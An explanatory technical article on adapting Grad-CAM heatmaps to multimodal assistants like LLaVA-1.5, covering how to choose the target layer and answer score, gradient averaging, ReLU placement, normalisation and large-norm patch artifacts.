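# Choosing Target Layers and Answer Scores for Grad-CAM in Multimodal Assistants

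## What is Grad-CAM, and why does an assistant leave two choices open?

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) shows which regions of an image a neural network's output depends on. It starts from one number the network computes, such as its score for "cat". It measures how that number would change if activations deep inside the network changed, then turns the measurements into a heatmap to lay over the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced the method in *Grad-CAM* (2016) for convolutional networks, the standard image models of the time. It works without retraining or changing the network, and needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass per image.

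Researchers have since applied Grad-CAM to multimodal assistants, models that take an image and text and generate a text answer. Such a model usually joins a vision encoder, a projector and a language model in sequence. Anyone who applies Grad-CAM to it must choose a target layer and a target score, choices that are almost automatic with a classifier. The target layer is the layer whose activations and gradients go into the map, and the target score is the single number to differentiate.

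### The original method

A convolutional classifier passes an image through a stack of layers, each of which outputs a set of channels. A channel is a small grid of numbers whose values are large where a particular pattern appears, such as an edge in an early layer or perhaps an ear in a late one. In a network such as VGG-16, which Selvaraju and colleagues studied, fully connected layers then combine all the channels into one score per class, and the softmax function converts these scores to probabilities. Grad-CAM uses the pre-softmax score.

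Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ for the number of grid positions, and $y^c$ for the score of class $c$. The gradient $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ is the rate at which the class score rises as that one activation rises. Averaging it over all positions gives each channel a single number, its pooled weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$$

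The map is the weighted sum of the channels, after the ReLU function has replaced every negative value with zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 this gives a 14 × 14 grid, which bilinear interpolation enlarges to the size of the image.

Suppose a layer had only two channels, one that responds to fur and one that responds to wheels. The fur channel has an activation of 2 in the top left corner, and the wheel channel has an activation of 3 in the bottom right. If their pooled weights for "cat" are 0.5 and −0.2, the weighted sum is 1 in the top left and −0.6 in the bottom right, and the ReLU sets the −0.6 to 0. All the information about location comes from the activations, because averaging the gradients over positions leaves only a single weight for each channel.

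For one family of networks the averaging loses nothing. These networks themselves average each channel over the grid and add up the averages with learned weights $w_k^c$, so that

$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} A^k_{ij}$$

The gradient is then $w_k^c/Z$ at every position, the pooled weight is that same number, and the map, before the ReLU, divides the class score exactly among the positions of the grid. This is class activation mapping (CAM), the earlier method that Grad-CAM generalises. For other networks, Selvaraju and colleagues call the pooled weight a "partial linearization" of everything between the target layer and the score. This is a straight-line approximation, and it may be poor when there is a lot of computation between the two.

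The ReLU has a more practical justification. Selvaraju and colleagues argued that negative positions probably belong to other classes in the picture. They checked this by drawing a box around the largest hot region of each map and comparing it with the labelled box on ImageNet photographs. Leaving out the ReLU raised the error from 59.65% to 74.98%, while taking the maximum of the gradients instead of their average barely changed it (59.96%). This kind of test measures plausibility, or how well a map matches the region a person would mark. To measure faithfulness, or how well a map shows what the output depends on, they covered patches of the image one at a time and recorded how the class score changed. Over 2,510 images, the Grad-CAM maps had a rank correlation of 0.254 with these changes, which is weak but higher than that of the rival methods, including CAM (0.208).

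The last convolutional layer is the deepest layer that can still produce a map, because the fully connected layers after it have no spatial grid. Depth is useful because later layers respond to object parts and whole objects, while early layers respond to local texture. When Selvaraju and colleagues moved the target layer towards the input in AlexNet and VGG-16, the maps for "tiger cat" located the animal progressively worse, though they judged this by eye. In a 200-layer residual network, neighbouring layers mostly gave similar maps, with larger differences where the layer dimensions changed.

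The same paper also applied Grad-CAM to tasks other than image classification. For a captioning model, Selvaraju and colleagues differentiated the log-probability of the whole caption. For a model that answered questions about images by choosing among 1,000 fixed answers, they differentiated the score of one answer. When the question was about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map highlighted the red lower part for "red", the yellow cap for "yellow", and the whole hydrant for "yellow and red". The target score was therefore a choice from the start, but there was less choice of target layer because both systems began with an ordinary convolutional network.

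### One question on its way through LLaVA-1.5

Liu, Li and colleagues introduced LLaVA-1.5 in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). It is old by the standards of late 2026, but its parts are arranged in a simple sequence, and papers as recent as *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) still report experiments on it.

One of Liu and colleagues' demonstration images shows a man ironing clothes on the back of a yellow SUV. They asked LLaVA-1.5 for the colour of the man's shirt, in a single word or phrase, and it answered "Yellow". A heatmap is useful here because the SUV is yellow too, and the answer alone does not show which yellow object it depended on.

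The image is first made into a square of 336 × 336 pixels. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes cropping the image, whereas *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes padding it. Anyone drawing a heatmap needs to know which method was used, because the map belongs over the square that the model received, not over the original photograph. The model then splits the square into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which form a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches.

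These patches enter the vision encoder, a transformer from CLIP, a model trained to match images with their descriptions. The encoder has 24 layers and holds one vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch. In every layer, an operation called attention lets each vector take in information from all the others, so the vector for a patch of shirt may already contain information about the car.

Next, the projector, a small two-layer network, maps each patch's vector into the input space of the language model. In the larger, 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, this turns a 576 × 1,024 array into one of 576 × 5,120, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024). Each resulting vector is a visual token, which represents one image patch in the language model's input sequence. (In some other models, a visual token represents several merged patches.) Neo and colleagues note that the projector's output has no meaning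 when read through the model's vocabulary.

The visual tokens are in the same sequence as the text tokens, which are vectors for words and word pieces. In LLaVA-1.5, a fixed system prompt comes before the image and the user's question comes after it (*LLaVA-Mini*, 2025). *From Redundancy to Relevance* (Zhang, Quan and colleagues, 2024) gives positions 35 to 611 for the visual tokens, which is 576 tokens if position 611 is excluded. The starting position depends on the length of the system prompt, so users should look it up for their own model rather than copy this one.

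The language model, Vicuna, then processes the whole sequence. The 7-billion-parameter version has 32 blocks, and the vector that a block holds at one position is a hidden state. Each block adds to the hidden state and does not replace it. With $h_p^{l}$ for the hidden state at position $p$ after block $l$,

$$h_p^{l} = h_p^{l-1} + a_p^{l} + f_p^{l}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of attention and $f$ that of a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Attention in the language model runs one way only: a position can draw on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones. Because the question follows the image, the hidden states at the visual-token positions are the same whatever the user asks. The question can influence a map taken there only through the gradients.

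At the last position the model has to produce a word. It normalises the final hidden state and multiplies it by an output matrix, which Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, call the unembedding. The product is a list of logits, one unnormalised score for every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities, and the logarithm of a probability is a log-probability:

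$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}, \qquad \log p_v = z_v - \log\sum_u e^{z_u}$$

The two scores are not interchangeable. In the second formula, the log-probability of "yellow" falls when the logit of "red" or any other token rises, even if the logit of "yellow" stays the same.

Liu and colleagues used greedy decoding in their evaluations, where the token with the highest logit becomes the next token of the answer. The model appends this token to the sequence, computes new logits at the new last position, and repeats this until it produces a token that marks the end.

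### Where the classifier's defaults run out

The last convolutional layer is an obvious choice in VGG-16 because the grid ends there. But in LLaVA-1.5 the 576 positions persist from the first layer of the vision encoder to the last block of the language model, and a user can arrange the numbers at those positions into a 24 × 24 map at any layer. The layer counts in *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) and the vector widths in *ViCA* (2026) give the following candidates for the 7-billion-parameter version.

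| Where the activations come from | Layers | Numbers per image |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 24 | 576 × 1,024 |
| Projector output | 1 | 576 × 4,096 |
| Language-model blocks, at the visual-token positions | 32 | 576 × 4,096 |

That makes 57 candidates, or 65 in the 13-billion-parameter version, whose language model has 40 blocks. The number grows if you count the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer separately. Some candidates may not work. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the original LLaVA, reports experiments with features from before and after the encoder's last layer. If a model uses the features from before that layer, the layer doesn't affect the answer, so its gradient is zero.

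The old arguments for choosing a deep layer are also somewhat weaker for transformers. Shallow convolutional layers give poor maps partly because each position covers only a small part of the image, but in a transformer attention can reach across the whole image from the first layer. Each round of attention can also mix information from elsewhere into the vector at a position, so at deeper layers it is less safe to infer that a patch matters because its position does. Choosing an earlier layer leaves more computation for the straight-line approximation to cover. According to Neo and colleagues, the language model holds more than 95% of the parameters of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and for a map taken at the vision encoder, all of the language model's computation lies between the target layer and the score.

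The user also has to choose a score. A classifier has one output per class, so the user picks a class, but an assistant generates a sequence, and the same content can appear at different places in it. When Liu and colleagues put the shirt question to a partly trained LLaVA without asking for a short reply, it answered "The man is wearing a yellow shirt." When they asked for a single word or phrase, it answered "Yellow." The colour comes first in the short answer but after five other words in the long one, and those words are part of the model's input by the time it computes a logit for "yellow". "The score for the answer" could therefore mean the logit of the colour word, its log-probability, the gap between "yellow" and "red", or some total over the sentence. A natural total is the log-probability of the whole answer. The original LLaVA paper defines the probability of an answer as the product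 of its tokens' probabilities, each given the image, the question and the tokens before it, so the answer's log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. But with that sum, "the" and "wearing" influence the map as well as "yellow".

LLaVA-CAM, an early adaptation of Grad-CAM for assistants by Zhang and colleagues, illustrates both choices. It averages the maps from several noisy copies of the image. For the target score, they add up one value per answer token, but they describe these values as probabilities in one line and logits in the next, and the two have different gradients. For the target layer, they name the "last layer of the image encoder/LLM decoder", which could mean either of two places with the whole language model between them. They also drew maps at successive depths of the language model. On science questions, maps from early layers focused on the relevant part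 of the image, while those from deep layers were scattered. The choice of layer could therefore change what a reader concludes about the basis for the answer.

Grad-CAM needs the activations at the target layer and a backward pass from the score to that layer, and a service that returns only text provides neither. The company that runs a closed model can compute Grad-CAM maps for it, but outsiders can do so only for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Two recent examples are much newer than LLaVA-1.5. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the October release of a natively multimodal model with 816 billion parameters. In December, *Molmo 3* (Wiggers, 2026) presented a family of vision-language models from the research institute Ai2, with open weights, data and code.

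## How is the Grad-CAM formula carried over to tokens?

Grad-CAM's formula needs a grid of positions with several channels at each position. A transformer has a list of vectors instead, one for each token. The usual adaptation treats each entry of a vector as a channel and each image patch as a grid position. For the language model of LLaVA-1.5-7B, this gives 4,096 channels on a 24 × 24 grid. The software can then draw a heatmap, but the user still has to decide whether to average the gradients, over which positions, and where to apply the ReLU.

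Published work often leaves these decisions out. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a closely related method to transformers that process images. Only 26 justified their adaptation or explicitly relied on earlier work that did, while 101 cited only methods for convolutional networks. Wall and colleagues also count well over 100 plausible maps for a standard classifier such as ViT-B/16, depending on the layer, the place within the layer and the weighting. They drew maps from ViT-B/16 for one photograph of a terrier. Some centred on the relevant region, some highlighted the surroundings, and some looked almost like an inverted picture of the object.

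### What the target layer must offer

A target layer is only useful if its activations at the image positions can influence the target score. ViT-B/16 adds a classification token to the patches, and only that token's final vector goes to the classifier. The patches' final vectors therefore have zero gradient, and averaging their gradients gives a nearly blank map. The output of LLaVA-1.5's last block has the same problem at the visual-token positions, because the logits come only from the last position.

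Some implementations take the channel weights from the gradient at the classification token and apply them to the patches. At the final layer, this can produce a colourful map of patch vectors that have no effect on the score. This problem is harder to notice than a blank map, so it is safer to check the gradients at the patch positions.

The influence can also be partial, because a gradient covers only the routes that pass through the chosen activations. Zhang and colleagues took LLaVA-CAM's activations just after the normalisation step that follows attention, where they found the maps clearest. In LLaVA-1.5, that normalised vector feeds only the block's feed-forward network, while the hidden state bypasses the network and continues to later blocks. A map taken there misses whatever the position contributes through the bypass, while one taken at the block's output includes both routes.

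Each position must also have a known place in the image. If the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5 start at position $s$ of the sequence, the token at position $p$ belongs in

$$\text{row } \left\lfloor \frac{p-s}{24} \right\rfloor, \qquad \text{column } (p-s) \bmod 24,$$

counting both from zero. If the start is wrong by one, the whole map moves sideways by a patch and one edge column wraps round to the other side. Some activations have no place in the image at all. In models with cross-attention, a separate step in which text tokens draw on image tokens, the step's output has one vector per text token. Wall and colleagues point out that these vectors can't form a picture.

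Finally, each vector must still describe mainly its own patch, and the gradients don't show whether it does. Suppose the vector for a patch of sky has taken in information about a dog through attention, and the answer "dog" depends on that vector. The map correctly highlights that position, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the sky mattered. This mixing increases with depth, and in Wall and colleagues' examples, intermediate layers often located the object more plausibly than the last layer did. That is a judgement by eye of plausibility, and it doesn't test whether the vectors were still local.

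### Averaging the gradients

Write $h_{p,k}$ for entry $k$ of the vector at position $p$, $y$ for the target score, and $g_{p,k} = \partial y / \partial h_{p,k}$ for the gradient. The version closest to the original averages the gradients over the set $V$ of visual positions:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{p \in V} g_{p,k}, \qquad M_p = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k h_{p,k}\Big)$$

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) computed Grad-CAM maps for LLaVA in *SurgXBench*, a benchmark of vision-language models on surgical images. They differentiated the logit of one answer token with respect to the last layer of the language model, then followed the standard steps.

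In *Interpreting Social Bias in LVLMs via Information Flow Analysis*, Ji, Jia and colleagues (2025) instead averaged over the whole sequence, including the text. They asked LLaVA models questions such as whether the main figure in a photograph was a nurse. They used the maps to select the image tokens that contributed most to the answer, then tested how much those tokens revealed about the person's gender, age or skin tone. The choice of average therefore affected which image tokens they tested.

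Another version doesn't average at all. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026), in *DEX-AR*, developed their own method for explaining assistants and compared it with several others, including this form of Grad-CAM:

$$M_p = \sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\big(g_{p,k}\, h_{p,k}\big)$$

Here the gradient at each token multiplies the activation at the same token. The ReLU also comes earlier, before the sum over channels.

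Other variants are also called Grad-CAM. Wall and colleagues describe a lung-nodule classifier whose developers averaged gradients over channels, which gives one weight per token instead of one per channel. Other researchers multiply gradients by attention weights, which set how much one token draws on another. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) does this for questions about charts.

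A small example shows how much the averaging matters. Take two patches with vectors $h_1 = (2,0)$ and $h_2 = (0,2)$, and gradients $g_1 = (1,0)$ and $g_2 = (-1,0)$. Add one text token with gradient $(0,3)$. The three versions give these maps:

| Version | Channel weights | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over visual positions | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the whole sequence | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |
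| No averaging | each patch's own gradient | 2 | 0 |

The first patch supports the answer through channel 1. At the second patch, channel 1 has a negative gradient but zero activation, so it contributes nothing. Averaging the gradients over the visual positions still cancels the first patch's positive gradient against the second patch's negative one. Averaging over the whole sequence highlights the second patch because the text token is sensitive to channel 2 and the second patch has a large value in that channel, even though the gradient of channel 2 at that patch is zero.

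In a real prompt, the text positions are fewer but can still matter. With 576 visual tokens and, say, 64 text tokens, the whole-sequence weight for each channel is 0.9 times the average visual gradient plus 0.1 times the average text gradient. The text contributes more to a channel's weight once its average gradient is more than nine times the visual one. In the last block, the text gradients can produce a map even when every visual gradient is zero.

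The product without averaging has a simple interpretation. To a straight-line approximation, the sum over channels at position $p$ is the amount by which the score would fall if the vector there became zero:

$$y(h) - y(h \text{ with } h_p = 0) \approx \sum_k g_{p,k}\, h_{p,k}$$

In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) introduced HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead of the channel's average gradient. They proved that when a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, the class score equals the sum of these products plus a constant. They also showed that averaging can highlight places that didn't raise the score. Averaging gives each channel a single weight, which can only scale the channel's spatial pattern or reverse it everywhere, even if the individual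 gradients would change it at only a few positions.

Draelos and Carin also found that averaging gives maps some qualities that users may like. Crowd workers compared 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps from a residual network, and for most object classes they more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly more with the objects' outlines, with an intersection over union of 31.8% against 29.1%. These are measures of plausibility, and a map can score well on them by spreading beyond the part of the object that the network used. On chest scans, Grad-CAM gave the impression that a network had identified lung abnormalities from the heart and body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

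The proof does not extend to assistants. Draelos and Carin say that neither method has a guarantee in networks with more layers after the target layer, and an assistant may have dozens. A vector of zeros is also an artificial comparison, since it doesn't represent a blank patch. There is still reason to distrust averaging in a transformer, because the effect of a channel at one position depends on how heavily later positions draw on that position and what they do with the information. Gradients can therefore differ in size and sign from patch to patch, and averaging removes those differences. Averaging can help if the gradients are mostly noise around a shared value, but a user would have to check that they are.

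### Where to apply the ReLU

The original Grad-CAM adds up the channels before applying the ReLU, so evidence against the answer can cancel evidence for it at the same position. In the version that Bousselham and colleagues tested, the ReLU removes negative products of gradient and activation before the sum. For a single token with gradient $(1,-1)$ and activations $(3,3)$, the products are 3 and −3. A ReLU on each channel gives $3 + 0 = 3$, while a ReLU after the sum gives 0.

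Applying a ReLU to each channel can never give a lower result than applying it after the sum, and with thousands of channels the result can be much higher. If the 4,096 products at a position were independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their sum would have mean 0 and standard deviation 64, so the position would have little net effect. The positive products alone would sum to about 1,630. Real channels are neither independent nor equal in size, but with the early ReLU a position may still look important because its vector and gradient are large, even if the contributions nearly cancel. The early ReLU suits a user who wants to find any evidence in favour of an answer. A user who wants the net effect of a position needs to apply the ReLU after the sum, or leave it out and show negative values in a second colour.

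Some attention-based versions apply the ReLU to the gradient before multiplying. Attention weights are never negative, so this removes exactly the negative products. But hidden-state entries can have either sign. A gradient of −1 and an activation of −3 give a product of 3, which is evidence for the answer, but a ReLU on the gradient would discard it.

### Averaging over noisy copies of the image

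LLaVA-CAM's average over noisy copies is a separate step from the averaging of gradients. With $x$ for the image and $\varepsilon_i$ for the random noise added to its pixels in copy $i$, the final map is

$$\bar M_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M_p(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Gradients can change sharply with tiny changes to an image, and this average reduces the effect of such jumps. It requires one forward and one backward pass per copy. The result has a slightly different meaning, because it describes the model's behaviour on a neighbourhood of images and not on the original alone. The target answer should stay fixed across the copies. Otherwise, if the model answers "yellow" for one copy and "white" for another, the average mixes explanations of two different answers.

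Averaging over noisy copies does not fix the cancellation in the two-patch example. If the gradients at the two patches are equal in size and opposite in sign in every copy, every map is blank and so is their average. LLaVA-CAM also applies the ReLU to each map before averaging, which introduces a bias. A position with values of 1 and −1 in two copies ends up with 0.5, although its average effect is zero. Using more copies makes the average more stable but doesn't remove this bias.

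Reproducing LLaVA-CAM also requires deciding how much noise to add, because Zhang and colleagues use their noise setting as the variance in the formula but call it the standard deviation in the text. A setting of 0.01 would mean a standard deviation of 0.1 under the formula and 0.01 under the text.

### What normalisation and enlargement hide

Before display, most software rescales the map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This is min-max normalisation:

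$$\tilde M_p = \frac{M_p - \min M}{\max M - \min M}$$

Min-max normalization turns patch values of 0, 10 and 20 into 0, 0.5 and 1. It gives the same result for 0, 0.001 and 0.002, although these are 10,000 times smaller and may be little more than rounding error. An answer that hardly depended on the image can therefore have as bright a heatmap as one that depended on it heavily. If every patch has the same value, normalization gives 0/0, which the code has to handle separately.

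Subtracting the minimum can also exaggerate contrast. Values of 100, 101 and 102 become 0, 0.5 and 1, so a nearly even map looks sharply focused. This matters most with a ReLU on each channel, which tends to give every position a high starting value. Zhang and colleagues instead divide by the maximum, which turns the same values into about 0.98, 0.99 and 1. The map still looks even, but its absolute strength is lost. The remedy is to report the minimum and maximum before normalisation and to use one scale for any maps that readers will compare. Even then, raw values from different layers may not be comparable, because the size of the activations and gradients varies with depth.

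The order of steps also matters when a user combines several maps. Bousselham and colleagues' version of Grad-CAM adds up the raw maps of all answer tokens and then normalises the total, so a token with large gradients can dominate. If each map were normalised first, a faint map for "the" would count as much as a strong one for "yellow". Ji and colleagues average maps from several layers and keep the tokens above a threshold, but their formula doesn't rescale the layers before averaging. If one layer gives two patches values of 10 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1, the averages are 5 and 0.5, so the second layer has almost no effect on which patch passes.

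Enlarging the map with bilinear interpolation hides how coarse it is. In LLaVA-1.5, each value stands for a patch of 196 pixels. Bilinear interpolation fills the space between patch centres with intermediate values, so a single strong patch becomes a smooth, round spot. The map has no detail finer than a patch, even if the spot seems to follow the edge of a small object. Nearest-neighbour enlargement gives every pixel the value of its own patch, so the true resolution is visible as squares.

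## What does a map taken at the vision encoder show?

A map taken at the vision encoder shows which patch vectors the answer was sensitive to at one encoder layer. The encoder computes these vectors without the question, so the question can affect the map only through the gradients.

### The last block that counts

LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder has 24 blocks, but the projector takes its input from block 23. The default configuration on Hugging Face's *LLaVa* page sets the feature layer to −2, the second from the end, and *OnceSelect* (2026) describes the same set-up. Block 24 therefore has no effect on the answer, so anyone who literally follows Zhang and colleagues' instruction to use the "last layer of the image encoder" will get a blank map or an error.

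It is easy to be off by one, because block 23 has a different index in each of two lists. Software usually counts blocks from zero, so block 23 has index 22 in the list of blocks. Its output has index 23 in the library's list of hidden states, which starts with the input to the first block and so has 25 entries.

The same default appears in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* for LLaVA-NeXT, a successor model. The library also accepts a list of layers and joins their features before the projector. If a model used blocks 15 and 23, a map at block 15 would cover both routes to the projector, but a map at block 23 would miss the features that went there directly from block 15.

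In the original LLaVA paper, Liu and colleagues got 90.92% accuracy on science questions with features from before the vision encoder's last layer and 89.96% with features from the last layer. They guessed that the last layer holds more global and abstract properties of the image, and the layer before it more local detail. Another possible reason is that CLIP matches images to captions through a class token, so its final patch vectors had no direct role in training. Cheng (2025) points out a similar problem in transformers that classify from the class token alone, where the last layer's other tokens go untrained.

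### Where to take the activations within a block

Guides written for image classifiers can mislead here. The final patch outputs of a ViT-style classifier have zero gradient, so pytorch-grad-cam's *Introduction*, the documentation of a popular Grad-CAM package, suggests targeting the first normalisation step of the last block. MMPretrain's *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization* gives the same advice. In LLaVA-1.5, that step is in block 24, which the model does not use.

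Moving the same choice back to block 23 does produce a map, but an incomplete one. Write $e_p^{l}$ for the encoder's vector at position $p$ after block $l$, with position 0 for the class token. Block 23 computes

$$n_p = \mathrm{LN}_1(e_p^{22}), \qquad u_p = e_p^{22} + \mathrm{Attn}_p(n_0,\dots,n_{576}), \qquad e_p^{23} = u_p + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{LN}_2(u_p)\big)$$

where LN is layer normalisation and MLP is the block's feed-forward network. In the last block of a classifier, a patch can reach the score only if the class token draws on it through attention, and that route passes through $n_p$. The first normalisation therefore covers everything the patch contributes. In block 23 of LLaVA-1.5, the patch's own output also goes to the projector, and the term $e_p^{22}$ reaches that output without passing through $n_p$. A map at $n_p$ misses this second route.

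| Point in block 23 | What the map covers |
|---|---|
| First normalisation | What the patch passes on through this block's attention |
| Attention output | What attention has just added to the patch's vector |
| Second normalisation | What the patch passes on through the feed-forward network |
| Block output | Everything the patch's vector passes to the projector |

The block output is the natural first choice in LLaVA-1.5 because all information from the image to the answer passes through it. The attention output is the hardest to interpret as a location because it mixes information from many positions.

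For a plain classifier, there is a further reason to prefer the normalisation step to a block output. The patch outputs of the second-to-last block reach the score only through the next normalisation, which removes a vector's overall size. Doubling such a vector leaves the score unchanged, apart from a tiny constant in the normalisation formula. It follows that, at every patch,

$$\sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial e_{p,k}}\, e_{p,k} \approx 0$$

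This sum is exactly the version of Grad-CAM that doesn't average gradients and applies the ReLU last. The map would be almost blank even if the patches mattered a lot. Block 23 of LLaVA-1.5 doesn't have this problem, because its output enters the projector without another normalisation.

### From 577 vectors to a grid

The encoder represents each image as 577 vectors, one for the class token and 576 for the patches. LLaVA-1.5 drops the class token before the projector, and the user also has to drop it before arranging the rest in a 24 × 24 grid. *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models* shows the same operation turning 145 tokens into a 12 × 12 grid. The code also has to move the channels to the dimension that Grad-CAM software requires.

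The class token comes first. If the code removes the last vector instead, the remaining 576 still fit the grid and the software raises no error, but every remaining patch shifts by one place and the class token appears in the top left corner. Other encoders have more tokens to remove. For example, the classifier DeiT adds a distillation token, and some versions of the encoder DINOv2 add four "registers", which are tokens that don't represent any part of the image.

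Any gradient average should also exclude the class token. At the output of block 23 its gradient is zero, so including it would only multiply every weight by 576/577. At earlier blocks the class token can influence the patches through attention, so including its gradient would change the channels' relative weights. The map omits whatever the image contributes through the class token at those blocks.

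### How the question enters the map

The encoder's activations are the same whether the question comes before or after the image. Liu and colleagues used both orders when they trained the original LLaVA, and they kept the encoder's weights frozen throughout. Gradients can still pass back through a frozen encoder, as long as the software records them.

The gradient starts at the target score and passes back through the language model and the projector, so it does depend on the question and the answer. With averaged gradients, all of this information has to fit into one weight per channel. For two questions $q$ and $q'$ about the same image, the maps before the ReLU differ by

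$$\sum_k \big(\alpha_k(q) - \alpha_k(q')\big)\, e_{p,k}$$

The activations $e_{p,k}$ are the same in both maps. Each question therefore produces a different mixture of the same 1,024 patterns, and two patches with identical vectors get identical values whatever the user asks.

Averaging the gradients matters for the man in the yellow shirt on the yellow SUV. Suppose there are only two patches and three channels, which respond to yellow, cloth and metal. The shirt patch has the vector (2, 1, 0) and the car patch has (2, 0, 1). Suppose also that the answer depends only on the shirt, with a gradient of (1, 0, 0) at the shirt patch and zero at the car patch. The average gradient is (0.5, 0, 0), which gives both patches a value of 1. Without averaging, the shirt gets 2 and the car gets 0. The map was made to show which yellow object the answer depended on, and the averaged version can't show that.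 A real encoder has many more channels, some of which may separate the two objects, but the averaged map will separate them only if its weights happen to favour those channels.

### Earlier and later blocks

Every block up to 23 can produce a map, and *Seeing Before Answering* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared what different blocks contain. It took two trained video assistants and gave the projector features from different encoder layers in turn. Video-LLaVA has a 24-layer CLIP encoder, and LLaVA-Video has a 27-layer SigLIP encoder. Both normally use the second-to-last layer, but across seven benchmarks for each assistant, that layer was the best in only one of the 14 cases.

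The best layer for the CLIP model was always between 20 and 23. Accuracy levelled off from about layer 18 and fell at layer 24. The SigLIP model did best with its last layer on five of the seven benchmarks, so not all encoders show this drop at the end. The gains over the default were small, at 3.3 percentage points in one case and at most 1.7 in the others. On one test with 500 questions, a one-point gain meant only five more correct answers.

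The shallow and middle layers did much worse, but this is weak evidence that they lack useful information, because the projectors had been trained on the second-to-last layer and Liu, Yang and colleagues did not retrain them. They also found that features generally varied more across 100 images in deeper layers. But they averaged each image's patch vectors before measuring this, so the result can't show whether a vector still describes its own patch.

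*Multimodal Language Models See Better When They Look Shallower* (2025) is more favourable to earlier CLIP layers. In one comparison, the second-to-last layer was best on only three of 11 subtasks, while shallow and middle layers were best on seven. Questions about position and about whether an object exists benefited most from middle layers.

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about the features in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*. They generated simulated traffic scenes that differed in one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present, and trained linear classifiers to detect the difference from the activations at each layer of small assistants, including Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3.5-2B. The presence of an object was easy to detect from the middle of the encoder onwards. Which way an object faced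 did not correspond to a consistent direction in the activations, although the spatial arrangement of the patch vectors sometimes revealed it. For a question about which way a car faces, a Grad-CAM map may therefore highlight the car without showing which aspect of its appearance led to the answer.

None of these experiments tested heatmaps. Feeding features from block 18 to the projector changes the model and perhaps its answer, whereas a Grad-CAM map at block 18 explains the original answer, which the model computed using blocks 19 to 23 as well. The results are a reason to compare maps from a few blocks, ranging from the middle of the encoder through block 23, but they don't show which map is most faithful. For LLaVA-1.5, blocks 12, 18 and 23 would be a reasonable start. If a region is bright only at block 23, attention may have moved information into it from elsewhere in the image.

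### Background patches with very large vectors

Mixing is most extreme in a few patches. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that some patch vectors have a far larger norm, or length, than the others. These vectors appear mostly in uninformative background areas, and the model uses them for internal computation. Darcet and colleagues addressed this by training the model with registers, extra tokens that take over this role so that the patch vectors can describe the image.

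Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the large-norm vectors in one CLIP-type encoder to the feed-forward network of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons appeared to produce them. They could move the large-norm vectors to any patch they chose by changing the activations of such neurons. They also trained linear classifiers on single vectors from DINOv2. Accuracy on ImageNet was 84.5% with a large-norm vector, 85.6% with the class token and 73.3% with a patch from the centre of the image. A large-norm vector from a patch of blank sky can therefore hold a good summary of the whole image.

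If such a patch lights up in a Grad-CAM map, its location therefore means little. The size of its vector can also distort the map. With averaged gradients, the value at a patch before the ReLU is

$$\sum_k \alpha_k e_{p,k} = \lVert \alpha \rVert\, \lVert e_p \rVert \cos\theta_p$$

where $\theta_p$ is the angle between the patch's vector and the channel weights. If most vectors have a norm of 15 and one has a norm of 75, that one gets five times the value at the same angle. After division by the maximum, the other patches fall to 0.2 and look almost dark. If the angle is greater than 90 degrees, the ReLU removes the large vector and the problem is invisible.

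*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) reports large-norm vectors in small models too, although Darcet and colleagues had linked them to large ones. It also reports patches that drew unusually strong attention without having a large norm, so checking norms won't catch every misleading patch. Newer models may include registers from the start, as does *VGGT-Ω* (2026), which processes several images of a scene together.

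A user can draw the norms $\lVert e_p \rVert$ as a second 24 × 24 map and compare it with the heatmap. Bright patches with exceptional norms should not count as evidence about their location. Taking activations after a normalisation step reduces the effect of size but doesn't restore the lost local information. (The language model can have large-norm tokens of its own, so a clean encoder is no guarantee for maps taken later.)

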